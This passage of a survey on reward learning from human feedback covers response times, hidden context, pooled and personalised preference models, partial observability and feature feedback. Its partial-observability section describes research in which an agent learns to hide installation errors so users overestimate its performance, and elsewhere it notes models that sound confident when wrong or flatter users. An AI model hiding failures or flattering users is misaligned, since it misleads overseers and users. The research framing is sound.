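"My eyesight is poor", skill questions and the remark about the recording all pass this test, but distinguishability queries don't. If the owner says only that the first pair is easier to compare, the robot can already rule out every set of weights that makes the difference larger in the second pair. Her answer has a target (two pairs of whole trajectories) and a value (which difference is greater), so it is instance-level feedback with an unusual kind of value. Feng and colleagues describe it as a way to express strength of preference.

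In the simplest drift-diffusion model, a learner has no reason to store thinking time in C and lower β for slow answers. Each path of evidence that reaches the barrier for A after nine seconds has a mirror image that reaches the barrier for B after nine seconds. The path to A is exp(2au) times as likely, however long the paths take. So when a person compares the same two clips repeatedly, her slow answers are just as accurate as her quick ones. Slow answers are wrong more often overall because more of them come from close comparisons. In this model, a learner can use thinking time to infer the size of the reward difference and the person's caution, but not whether a particular answer to a given question is right.

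Real people's attention varies from one answer to the next, so slower answers to the same question can be less accurate. Response time can therefore be partly context, but a learner that treats it only as context loses information about reward.

The tidying robot can draw the wrong conclusion from a slow answer. Suppose the owner takes a long time to pick the careful clip. If the robot attributes the delay to a poor recording, it lowers β and keeps its three hypotheses, all of which imply a difference of 1 between the clips. But if she was slow because the choice was close, all three hypotheses are doubtful. She may value care and speed about equally, which would make the two clips worth the same to her.

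The claim that meta-level feedback yields only context is therefore true as a definition, but it doesn't fit two of the examples given for it. A more workable approach is to let one input produce a target, a value and context together, and to include the time in the likelihood:

P(choice, time | r, C) = P(time | r, C) × P(choice | time, r, C)

Response times are useful for learning preferences because they usually don't depend on C alone. If they did, the first factor would be the same for every reward function and would cancel out.

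### Distraction, haste and overconfidence

Even with the right formula, the learner has to guess why an answer was slow or a comparison felt easy. A pair can be easier to compare because the person cares more about the difference or because the clips are clearer. Some differences are easy to see but don't matter, such as the colour of the robot's duster.

The next table applies the drift-diffusion model to an owner whose true difference in reward is 1, except where she has a weak preference. In each case, the learner assumes she has a barrier of 1 and is paying attention.

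| Situation | Picks the better option | Mean time | Strength the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear clips, full attention | 88% | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Weak preference (true difference 0.25) | 62% | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Unclear clips, so evidence builds up at a quarter of the speed | 62% | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Interruptions that add 2 units to every answer | 88% | 2.76 | 0.28 |
| Haste (barrier of 0.5) | 73% | 0.23 | 2.00 |

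A weak preference and an unclear recording produce the same choices and response times, so no amount of this data can distinguish them without the owner's remark about the recording. This is the strongest argument for meta-level feedback in the strict sense, because the remark adds information that the answers don't contain.

Interruptions lengthen a person's response times, which makes her seem nearly indifferent between the options, although her choices are as accurate as before. If the learner knows how often she picks the better option, it can notice that her response times are too long for someone so consistent, but it can't do this with only one answer per question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers' varying focus is a problem for their method, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable responses.

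The hasty owner is harder to deal with because her speed makes her look sure of herself. Her answers are less reliable than usual, but a learner that treats quick answers as a sign of strong preference will infer a preference twice as strong as the real one. This error doesn't change the ranking of options for one person who is always equally hasty, but it matters when a learner pools answers from several people or when somebody gets more careless towards the end of a long session.

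People can also be quick and confident because something has misled them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that language models trained with human feedback can sound confident when they are wrong, and that people may reward them for it. If a reviewer believes such an answer, she may choose it quickly and say the comparison was easy. Response times and distinguishability queries would then both give her mistake more weight. A few questions with independently checked answers could expose such mistakes, provided they include falsehoods as persuasive as the ones she normally sees.

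## What goes wrong when the circumstances behind an answer are unknown?

Poor eyesight makes an owner's answers less reliable without changing what she wants, but other circumstances change what an answer means. Two owners comparing the same clips of a robot may give opposite answers because one has delicate glasses on every shelf and the other has an almost empty flat, and neither is mistaken. An owner who prefers the clip in which the robot pushed a broken vase behind the sofa may also have judged correctly, given what she could see on camera.

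Lowering β can't correct for either circumstance. The learner has to know what this owner wants in her own home, or what she saw.

### Pooling people who want different things

Suppose the robot's manufacturer trains one reward model on answers from 100 owners. In clip A the robot cleans quickly, and in clip B slowly and carefully. Sixty owners have nothing fragile, and A is worth 1 more to them than B. The other forty have delicate glasses, and B is worth 10 more to them than A. Averaged over all owners, B is better by (40 × 10 − 60 × 1) / 100 = 3.4.

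If everyone almost always picks the clip they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers gives A a reward about 0.4 higher than B's, which is ln(0.6 / 0.4), and the robot learns to hurry in every home. The answers would look the same if B were worth only 0.1 more than A to the forty owners, but then A really would be better on average.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context: anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. They write the utility of an option as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context. Here z is whether an owner has fragile things, but it could also be the criterion an annotator was told to apply, or a passing error of judgement. The pooled data contain only p(a, b), the share of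 contexts in which a is better than b. From these data, a standard preference model ranks options by their Borda count, a rule that also appears in voting theory:

BC(a) = the average of p(a, b) over all options b

This holds because maximum likelihood adjusts the rewards until each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches its win rate in the data. An option with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the rewards must rank the options in the same order as the win rates. A small penalty on large rewards keeps the solution finite and doesn't change the order. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any reward.

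Mistakes can improve the result, because people with weak preferences make more of them than people with strong ones. If the owners' β is 1, the sixty pick A only 73 per cent of the time, while the forty still pick B almost every time. A then wins 44 per cent of the comparisons, and the model ranks B first. In this example, that happens whenever β is below about 1.6.

The Borda count also depends on which other clips the manufacturer includes. Suppose it adds clip C, in which the robot is as careful as in B but misses a corner. Everyone likes C slightly less than B, the sixty still prefer A to both B and C, and the forty prefer both to A. With nearly noiseless answers, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, but B wins (40 + 100) / 2 = 70 per cent. B now ranks first, although everyone's preference between A and B is unchanged.

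So the pooled ranking can differ from the majority's preferences as well as from average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it can differ from both even when the majority and average utility agree on every pair. This happens with the same three clips if the sixty owners are the ones who care by 10 and the forty care by 1.

The ranking does match average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation, independently, to every option. Some errors of judgement may meet this condition. Owning glasses lowers the value of quick cleaning in particular, so it does not. No method can always recover average utility from comparisons whose context is missing.

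### Detecting a context nobody recorded

A learner may still be able to notice that something is missing. The distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues gives each option a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model fits both to the comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ([μ(a) − μ(b)] / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

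Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version divides the range into evenly spaced values and learns a probability for each. The spread represents disagreement between contexts, so it doesn't disappear with more data.

To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within options)

A value of 1 means that the options themselves explain all the variation in reward, and lower values suggest that something unrecorded matters.

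The first test used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was its number. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss, so the average utility was still the number. An ordinary preference model closely followed the Borda count, which ranks option 0.9 level with option 0.4. The distributional model correctly gave the options above 0.8 a wide spread of utilities.

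They then used a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. Annotators had judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but the reward model's input didn't include which criterion applied. The normal version gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, with the lowest r² for the combined data. But a single r² value can't show whether context is missing, because 0.53 was the result for the combined data in one version and for the harmlessness data alone in the other.

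Mixing the two criteria also affects safety. The researchers collected jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
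| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (second version) | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring rates each answer by the low end of its range of possible rewards, using the value that the reward has a 99 per cent probability of exceeding. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so its cautious score is low. Without this caution, the distributional model did worse than the ordinary one, so the whole benefit comes from the caution.

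Caution is a sensible rule for jailbreaks, where one of the two criteria should act as a veto, but it is less obviously right when the disagreement is about taste. The method also doesn't show who disagrees or how strongly. With the two original clips, the normal version would still give A the higher mean, because A wins more than half of the comparisons.

### Giving the reward model the context

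If the manufacturer records which owners have fragile things, it can include this in C and make the reward, r(s, a, C), depend on it. The model can then learn that A is better for some owners and B for others, and each robot can clean the way its owner prefers. Metz and colleagues also mention using a separate model for each group, which is simpler but requires enough answers from every group. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that separate models fitted groups of annotators better, though the work is preliminary and doesn't compare the gain with the extra computation.

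Often nobody has recorded the relevant fact, so the learner has to infer it from the person's earlier answers. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) infers a hidden variable for each user and conditions both the reward model and the policy on it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses a linear reward with different weights for each type of person.

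Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether such models learn what a user likes. Each model saw a user's earlier comparisons and had to predict which of two new answers the user would prefer. The users were artificial. In two datasets they cared about different aspects of an answer's quality, and in the third, PersonalLLM, they followed different mixtures of existing reward models. With a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the predictions were right this often:

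| Reward model | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no information about the user | 49.88% | 58.35% | 48.83% |
| Earlier comparisons placed in the prompt | 53.33% | 60.46% | 51.05% |
| Weights adapted to the user | 75.40% | 64.00% | 61.27% |

On two of the three datasets, the pooled model did no better than chance. Adding the user's earlier comparisons to the prompt helped surprisingly little, and a further test suggests why. The researchers swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in those comparisons, so that they described a user with the opposite taste. The models given the swapped comparisons still made the same prediction in 86 per cent of the cases they had previously got right. They were using the comparisons somehow, since their accuracy in training was much lower without them, but they may have used them only for clues such as which questions the user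 had asked.

Wang and colleagues developed the third method, which instead changes some of the model's weights after each earlier comparison. Each change adds a term for the chosen answer and subtracts one for the rejected answer, so swapping the labels reverses the change exactly, at least in the simplified model they analyse. In the experiments, swapping the labels altered 78 per cent of the predictions.

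The gains are much smaller with real people. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons from 131 visitors to Chatbot Arena and about 720 participants in PRISM, an international dataset on values and controversial topics. A language model generates a possible explanation for each of a user's choices, keeps the explanations that led to correct predictions, and uses them to write a short description of the user. It also selects the user's most informative past choices.

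These descriptions and examples raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model acting as judge from 56.7 to 62.0 per cent on Chatbot Arena. On PRISM, the examples alone raised it from 54.4 to 57.8 per cent. But an ordinary pooled reward model, trained on thousands of comparisons from the same source, reached 63.5 per cent on PRISM. Adding the descriptions raised that to 64.0 per cent, a change well within the margin of error. With an 8-billion-parameter model, adding them lowered accuracy from 64.3 to 63.1 per cent.

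Real users may disagree less than artificial ones, or they may have given too few answers to reveal their differences. The median user made 7 comparisons on Chatbot Arena and 22 on PRISM. The judge's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by almost 0.8 percentage points with each additional comparison, so a shortage of answers is probably part of the explanation.

### When the person sees only part of what happened

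The forty owners with glasses really do want careful cleaning. Someone with a restricted view may instead prefer a trajectory because she believes something false about it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model such a person with a belief B(τ′ | o), the probability she gives to each trajectory τ′ after seeing the observations o. She then compares options by their apparent return:

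apparent return = Σ B(τ′ | o) R(τ′)

A learner that assumes she saw everything will treat this as the true return, and the agent will learn to maximize it.

In one example, an agent has the task of installing graphics software while the user reads a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages, so if the log doesn't mention the software, the user can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

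Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, not trying is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −5 and a hidden failure is worth −6. Half of all attempts fail. When the log shows nothing, the user thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure, so she estimates the expected value as 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

| What the agent does | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
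| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Doesn't try | 0.0 | −1.2 |

Training on her answers produces an agent that hides errors. She would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above 5 in 6 before training favored an agent that doesn't hide them. Lang and colleagues call this behavior deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent makes people overestimate its performance more than the best agent would, and thereby raises its apparent return.

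Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In their other example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the user dislikes long logs. If she assumes that no message means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print a long log anyway. This is overjustification, in which the agent accepts a lower true return so that people underestimate that return less.

With unlimited comparisons and a fixed rule for what the person sees, an agent that looks best but isn't must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both, compared with a truly best agent that doesn't also look best. This follows because apparent return minus true return equals overestimation minus underestimation, and the agent that looks best has higher apparent return and lower true return than the truly best one.

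To correct for a restricted view, the learner must know what the person saw and what she concluded from it. The interface can record in C what she saw, but her conclusions are much harder to determine, because two people can interpret the same silent log differently. If the learner knows both, it can put the apparent return into the Bradley-Terry formula and look for the true rewards that best explain her choices.

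Even a learner with a perfect model of the user may not be able to work out her values from her answers. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. If she thinks hiding was switched on in 20 per cent of successes, the learner can infer only the average value she places on a success, which is 6. She might value a success at 6 whether errors are visible or hidden, or at 3.5 with errors visible and 16 with errors hidden, since 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 16 = 6. A learner that settles on the second pair of values will train the agent to hide errors.

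Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of these examples, with a simulated user whose beliefs the learner knew. The ordinary learner never found the best behaviour, while the corrected one found it in three of the four. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the answers left the reward ambiguous. They prove that when there is no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the reward.

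Nobody can list a human evaluator's beliefs about every possible trajectory, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models her beliefs about features instead. In a special case, where a language model understands the visible record no better than she does, the developer can make the correction simply by showing the reward model only what she saw. A model trained on visible logs might learn that error messages are bad, and then recognize a hidden one when it reads the full record. A model trained on full records would instead learn that hidden errors get good ratings. The paper presents the generalization from visible logs to full records as a theoretical possibility.

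People may also lack information because it concerns the future, or because they don't have time to read the whole record. *RLHS* (2025) argues that feedback goes wrong in the same way when people can't predict the consequences of an action, and proposes simulating them so that people can judge with hindsight. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) points out that evaluators may lack the time and capacity to assess a whole trajectory. In that case, a record of what was on the screen would overstate what they took in.

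A learner that mistakes false beliefs for unusual tastes can do damage. Suppose a robot learns a separate reward model for each of two owners, and only one of them checks behind the sofa. The other owner's answers suggest that she doesn't mind broken vases as long as the floor looks tidy. Her reward model will then reward the robot for hiding breakages in her home.

### Privacy, stereotypes and whose preferences count

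The context behind an answer can be more sensitive than the answer itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students, so pooled feedback trains the chatbot to mention them less. The company could fix this if it knew each user's family income, but it would have to ask teenagers for that information.

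*Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) notes that most work on personalised alignment assumes people's preference data can be collected centrally, which privacy constraints often prevent. Federated learning avoids central collection by training on each person's device and sharing changes to the model instead of the data. But recent federated work on human feedback has mostly learned a single policy for everyone, so it still has the problem of pooled preferences.

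Group labels such as age or religion are easy to store in C, but they are often poor guides to an individual. When Ryan and colleagues gave their largest judge the demographic details of PRISM participants, it was right 53.9 per cent of the time, slightly less than with no information about them. With the participants' past choices, it was right 57.8 per cent of the time. The smallest judge gained more from demographics. *Drift* (2025) adds that the profiles PRISM participants wrote may not match the preferences they applied when they judged answers. A group label may be a reasonable first guess about a new user, provided her own answers can override it.

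Past choices also have a drawback. Ryan and colleagues warn that a model fitted to one person's preferences may learn to produce the answers she most wants to hear.

Even when people's differences are known, somebody has to decide how to combine their preferences if they share a system. Average utility favours the forty owners with glasses, while a majority vote favours the other sixty. Averaging also assumes that one owner's 10 and another's 1 are in the same units, which can't be established from their choices. The Borda count avoids this assumption by replacing each person's reward for an option with its percentile among all the options, then averaging the percentiles. This gives little extra weight to extreme preferences, which is bad for the students who need grants but useful if the people with the most extreme preferences want something dangerous.

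The Borda count also rewards lying. Suppose the third clip shows the robot standing idle, which every owner likes least. If everyone is honest, quick cleaning wins 80 per cent of its comparisons and careful cleaning wins 70 per cent. If the forty owners who prefer careful cleaning claim to prefer an idle robot to a quick one, quick cleaning drops to 60 per cent and careful cleaning ranks first.

*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate objective and looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. The method excludes the careful clip with the missed corner, since everyone prefers B. It doesn't choose between A and B, because each is best for somebody. Giving each home its own reward model avoids that choice, unless two people with different tastes live in the same home.

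## Which level is worth asking for, and does combining them help?

Every question takes some of a person's time, so a fair comparison of feedback levels has to count effort as well as information. Few studies of reward learning measure both. Some of the clearest evidence comes from text classification, an older problem in which a program learns to sort documents into categories.

### Labelling words or labelling documents

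Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, let people teach a classifier in two ways. People could label a whole document (instance-level feedback) or say whether a word or phrase would help tell the categories apart (feature-level feedback). They judged only the relevance of a feature, not which category it indicated.

To measure how much perfect advice about features would help, the researchers first let software that knew every document's label pick the most informative words and phrases. They scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the right documents and includes few wrong ones. With seven labelled documents, the advice raised the average F1 on ten news topics from 0.36 to 0.48. On telling posts about cars from posts about motorcycles, F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.72. With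 1,000 labelled documents, classifiers did better when they kept all the features. Seven documents give a classifier little evidence about which of thousands of words are useful, but with 1,000 it can find the useful ones without advice.

Eight people then judged features, and afterwards documents, for five of the problems. They found 65 per cent of the 20 most informative features, and 58 per cent of the features they marked as relevant were in that top 20. The corresponding figures for the classifier's own choices after 50 labelled documents were 38 and 35 per cent. People took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a feature and 14.3 seconds to judge a document, although they rated documents slightly easier to judge.

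Raghavan and colleagues stored these judgements and used them to simulate a full teaching session. After each new document, the learner offered the person ten features and multiplied the counts of the relevant ones by ten, which pushed the classifier to rely on them. The F1 scores were:

| Problem | 7 documents | 7 documents plus features | 22 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
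| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Ten news events (average) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

(For the ten news events, the relevant words came from written topic descriptions, not from the participants.)

For the same number of documents, feature feedback helped in every row. But judging ten features takes about 28 seconds, twice as long as labelling a document. The first two documents came without feature questions, so the middle column represents seven documents and 50 features, or about 241 seconds of work, in which a person could label 17 documents. The last column takes 315 seconds and beats the middle one in four of the six rows. On those four problems, the advantage per minute is small or absent. This comparison may understate the benefit of feature feedback,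 because participants saw features one at a time, and Raghavan and colleagues expect that a list would be quicker.

Hurricane Mitch is the clear exception. Reports about it share words such as "storm" and "damage" with reports about another hurricane, George, but the name "Mitch" appears in 42 per cent of the documents about Mitch and in none about George. A person can point this out in three seconds, while the classifier had learned almost nothing about the topic after 22 documents. The learner gained little from feature questions after ten rounds on this problem, so it could have asked about features early and then only about documents.

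People may also be better at one level than at the other. One participant with no background in finance often confused earnings reports with reports about acquisitions, but she still found 14 of the 20 relevant features. Conversely, a participant didn't mark "ct" as relevant to earnings because she didn't realize it stood for cents until she read the documents. A system that mixes the two kinds of question, like the one in *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011), lets people learn such things while they teach.

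### A guarantee for explanations

Feature feedback can also limit how many mistakes a learner makes. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and names a feature that separates the two animals, "lives in water".

Their theorem makes three assumptions:

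- The examples fall into m groups, which the learner doesn't know, and all members of a group have the same label.
- For any two groups with different labels, there is a yes-or-no feature that is true of everything in one group and false of everything in the other.
- Whenever the learner makes a mistake, the teacher names such a feature.

"Lives in water" only has to separate the seahorse's group from the horse's. It doesn't have to separate all fish from all mammals, which it couldn't do because whales also live in water.

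Under these assumptions, the learner makes at most m² mistakes, however many features exist. It keeps a list of rules, each of which began with an example it got wrong. A rule consists of conditions that hold for that example's whole group, and a new item that meets them all gets the rule's label. If that label is wrong, the learner uses the teacher's feature to add a condition that excludes the new item's entire group from the rule. A rule can gain a condition this way at most m − 1 times, so it never has more than m conditions. No group can start two rules, because its later members already satisfy the first. So there are at most m rules with at most m conditions each, and every mistake adds exactly one condition.

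With ten groups (m = 10), the limit is 100 mistakes. Dasgupta and colleagues show that an unlucky sequence can force their algorithm to make at least (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 mistakes, or 36. If the teacher uses only k different features, the limit falls to km. In a test on 101 animals in seven classes, the program made 14 mistakes in one run, even though the simulated teacher picked at random among the features that separated each pair.

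The guarantee depends heavily on the teacher. The algorithm never removes a condition, so one wrong explanation can permanently exclude a group from its own rule. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper worried that the method shifts all the effort of building the model to the user. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studies the same protocol with a wider range of teachers.

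The theorem is also about the number of mistakes, not the time taken, and it applies only to fixed labels. The tidying robot's owner gives the same sort of explanation when she says she chose a clip because the robot was more careful in it. But yes-or-no conditions cannot represent how much speed she would give up for a little more care, and a reward function has to include that trade-off.

### Six types of simulated feedback

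The broadest comparison for agents that learn a reward is a 2025 study by Metz and colleagues. Software generated six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and "descriptive preferences", which compare two descriptions. The study covered ten environments. A simulated body learns to walk, run or swim in six, a robot arm handles an object in one, and a car drives in traffic in three. Each dataset contained 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 descriptions. The researchers trained a reward model on each type, trained an agent on that model's scores alone, and repeated this with five datasets.

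When the feedback contained no errors, the two descriptive types generally produced the best agents, but demonstrations produced the best ones in the swimming task. In three environments, agents trained on some types of feedback matched the expert agents that had trained on the true reward. In other environments, including swimming, the agents did significantly worse than the experts.

The simulated descriptions were unlike anything a person would say, so this evidence for feature-level feedback is weaker than it looks. The software took every state-action pair from the segments, up to 500,000, and grouped them by similarity into 10,000 clusters. It then averaged each cluster into one pair and labelled it with the cluster's average true reward. For the tidying robot, a description would give an exact arm angle, an exact distance from the vase and a value for every other component, followed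 by "reward 0.37".

Under the taxonomy's formal definition, that is closer to instance-level feedback, because the target is a complete state and action, even if it is an average that may never have occurred. Feedback such as "I like the yellow tablecloth" fixes only one component, and the experiment included no feedback of that kind. The experiment therefore shows that labelling typical moments works well, but provides little evidence about general remarks.

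The descriptions had two other advantages. One is that they can pick out particular moments within a segment. Suppose the tidying robot dusts well for 49 steps and knocks over a vase on the 50th. A low rating applies to the whole segment, so the reward model has to infer from other segments which step caused it. A description of the arm hitting the vase attaches the low reward to the moments when that happens. Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment showed a similar benefit from rewarding each sentence separately.

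Labels on descriptions also had the advantage of precision. Each was an exact average of the true reward, with no fixed limit on the information it could carry. A rating from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and a choice between two segments carries at most 1 bit.

In an early trial, the same researchers partly checked the effect of timing by applying all the feedback to single steps in one running task. When each reward model was an ensemble (several networks whose outputs are averaged), comparisons and descriptions both produced agents as good as one trained on the true reward, so comparisons were no longer at a disadvantage once the timing was equal. Ratings still did worse, and the trial had only four runs.

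Metz and colleagues also added random errors to the labels, in amounts meant to be comparable across feedback types. Descriptions were affected least, while ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. Part of this difference may also come from whether the feedback covers single steps or a whole segment. If 50 steps have independent errors with a typical size of 1, the error in their total is typically about 7, because many of the errors cancel out. An error in a single rating of the whole segment isn't reduced in this way. Some agents even improved with moderate noise, particularly those trained on corrections. The researchers suggest that noise mostly affects pairs of similar quality, so the reward model learns more from the clear cases.

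The ranking may also depend on the number of labels. With fewer labels, comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. The test was a little unfair to descriptions, because the software computed the clusters from the full dataset and then dropped some, instead of making fewer, broader clusters. But an owner will answer dozens of questions, not 10,000, so the results with few labels matter more to her.

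A more accurate reward model didn't reliably produce a better agent, either. On a four-legged walker task, the learned rewards correlated highly with the true reward, but the agents did poorly. With a simulated humanoid, the correlations were lower, but the agents still reached near-expert behaviour. Many studies compare feedback types by the accuracy of the reward model alone, so their comparisons can be misleading.

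These tests assume that every piece of feedback takes the same effort to give, whatever its type. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions would be hard to collect, and they cite one possible method from earlier work, which is to show people clusters of similar states.

### What different questions cost people

Experiments suggest that people give feature feedback faster when a system shows them a feature to judge than when they have to find and outline one themselves. Raghavan's participants took three seconds to judge a word they were shown. In the experiment by Koppol and colleagues, people took longer to mark the squares of a picture that justified a caption than to give the whole caption a thumbs-up, choose between two captions or write a new one. They were also less confident in the squares they marked than in the captions they wrote.

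Even the measures of effort conflict. Participants rated marking squares as the hardest of the four tasks, but they reacted fastest to the coloured circle during it, which should mean it occupied them least. Koppol and colleagues suggest that the longer task may have given people more chances to respond to the circle. In the lunar lander task, people preferred demonstrating to all other interactions, but with pictures they preferred giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A designer therefore can't assume one ranking of effort applies everywhere.

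### When should a person instruct, and when describe?

The value of a remark also depends on how long the agent will act on it. If the owner is about to leave the tidying robot alone with her glasses, she could say, "Put those glasses on the top shelf," which specifies one action, or "Glasses are fragile," which describes a feature.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, weigh up such remarks by the reward the agent will collect over a horizon of H decisions. The present decision is the one the speaker can see, and the others are unknown:

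U = (1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × average future reward

Suppose the instruction leads to a reward of 2 now and 0.2 in each later decision, because the robot will rarely face the same glasses in the same place again. The description leads to 1.5 now, because the robot may pick a worse shelf, and 0.9 in each later decision. For one decision, the instruction is better, at 2 against 1.5. Averaged over two decisions, the description is slightly better, at 1.2 against 1.1, and over four it is much better, at 1.05 against 0.65.

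In the researchers' simulations, a speaker who follows this formula also switches from instructions to descriptions as the horizon grows. At long horizons, the best description may concern a feature that is irrelevant to the current choice, and information about such a feature is hard to convey by judging the choice itself.

To test whether people do the same, they asked participants to guide tourists who were picking mushrooms. Each mushroom had a colour and a texture, each of which added to or subtracted from its value. The guides could see one patch of mushrooms, and the tourist would visit either only that patch or also one or three unknown patches. The guides used menus to choose either an instruction, such as to pick the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that blue is worth −2. After exclusions, 99 people remained, each of whom had advised 28 tourists.

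The guides mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit several, and 96 of the 99 guides used both. Their advice also reduced the regret of an agent that then learned by trial and error. After 25 choices, the agent's regret was 12.1 without advice and 10.2 with advice it interpreted literally.

The guides departed from the theory in one respect, often preferring a true description when exaggerating a feature's value would have led the tourist to better mushrooms. As in earlier experiments by members of the same team, participants knew the exact value of every feature. They also chose descriptions from menus instead of wording their own, so the experiment shows which remarks people consider useful, but not which they find easy to produce.

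### Combining answers from all three levels

A learner doesn't have to choose one level. Let D be the owner's comparisons, F her answers about features, and C the context. If all of these are independent once the reward weights w and her reliability β are known, the learner's joint belief is

P(w, β | D, F, C) ∝ P(w) × P(β | C) × Π P(choice | w, β) × Π P(feature named | w)

Π means multiplying over all answers of that kind. Summing the result over every possible β gives the belief about w alone. This version assumes the context affects only her reliability. If it also affects what she wants, as owning glasses does, P(w) becomes P(w | C).

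In the running example, the owner preferred the careful, slow, quiet clip and then said that care mattered most. The robot assumes β = 2 for a clear recording and β = 0.5 for a poor one, and that she names the right feature 90 per cent of the time. Its beliefs are then:

| What the robot takes into account | She cares only about the glasses | Speed | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her choice, clear recording | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.468 |
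| Her choice, poor recording | 0.384 | 0.233 | 0.384 |
| Her choice and "care", clear recording | 0.941 | 0.007 | 0.052 |
| Her choice and "care", poor recording | 0.918 | 0.031 | 0.051 |

The context matters much less once she has named a feature, because her choice is no longer the robot's main evidence.

The last row is calculated as if the poor recording affected only her choice and not her answer about the feature. That is doubtful, since she was looking at the same clips when she explained her choice. If the recording also lowered her chance of naming the right feature to 60 per cent, with 20 per cent for each wrong one, the beliefs would be 0.651, 0.132 and 0.217. The formula can allow for this if the probability of each feature answer also depends on C.

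Answers at one level can also help the robot to interpret answers at another. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent probability that the recording was clear. If she picks the careful clip and says "care", that probability rises to 58 per cent. If she picks the careful clip but says "speed", it falls to 33 per cent, because under the robot's three hypotheses someone who cares about speed would rarely choose the slow clip if she could see it properly. But she might have meant that she likes slowness, which none of the three hypotheses allows. An apparent contradiction can therefore be a sign of a bad answer or an incomplete list of hypotheses.

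Metz and colleagues combined feedback types more simply, by training a separate reward model on each of the six types, putting the outputs on a common scale and averaging them. Averaging doesn't accumulate evidence as the joint posterior does. Suppose comparisons can't separate two hypotheses but descriptions can. Multiplying the probabilities favors the hypothesis that fits the descriptions, whereas averaging the two models gives half the weight to the one trained on comparisons, which may have learned the wrong hypothesis.

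In one running task, the ensemble matched the best single feedback type and clearly beat the average of the six, but in a walking task it was no better than that average. In the early trials, most pairs that excluded corrections, the weakest type there, did better than either type alone. Adding corrections tended to make the combination worse. Using more types therefore doesn't always help, at least when each one gets an equal vote.

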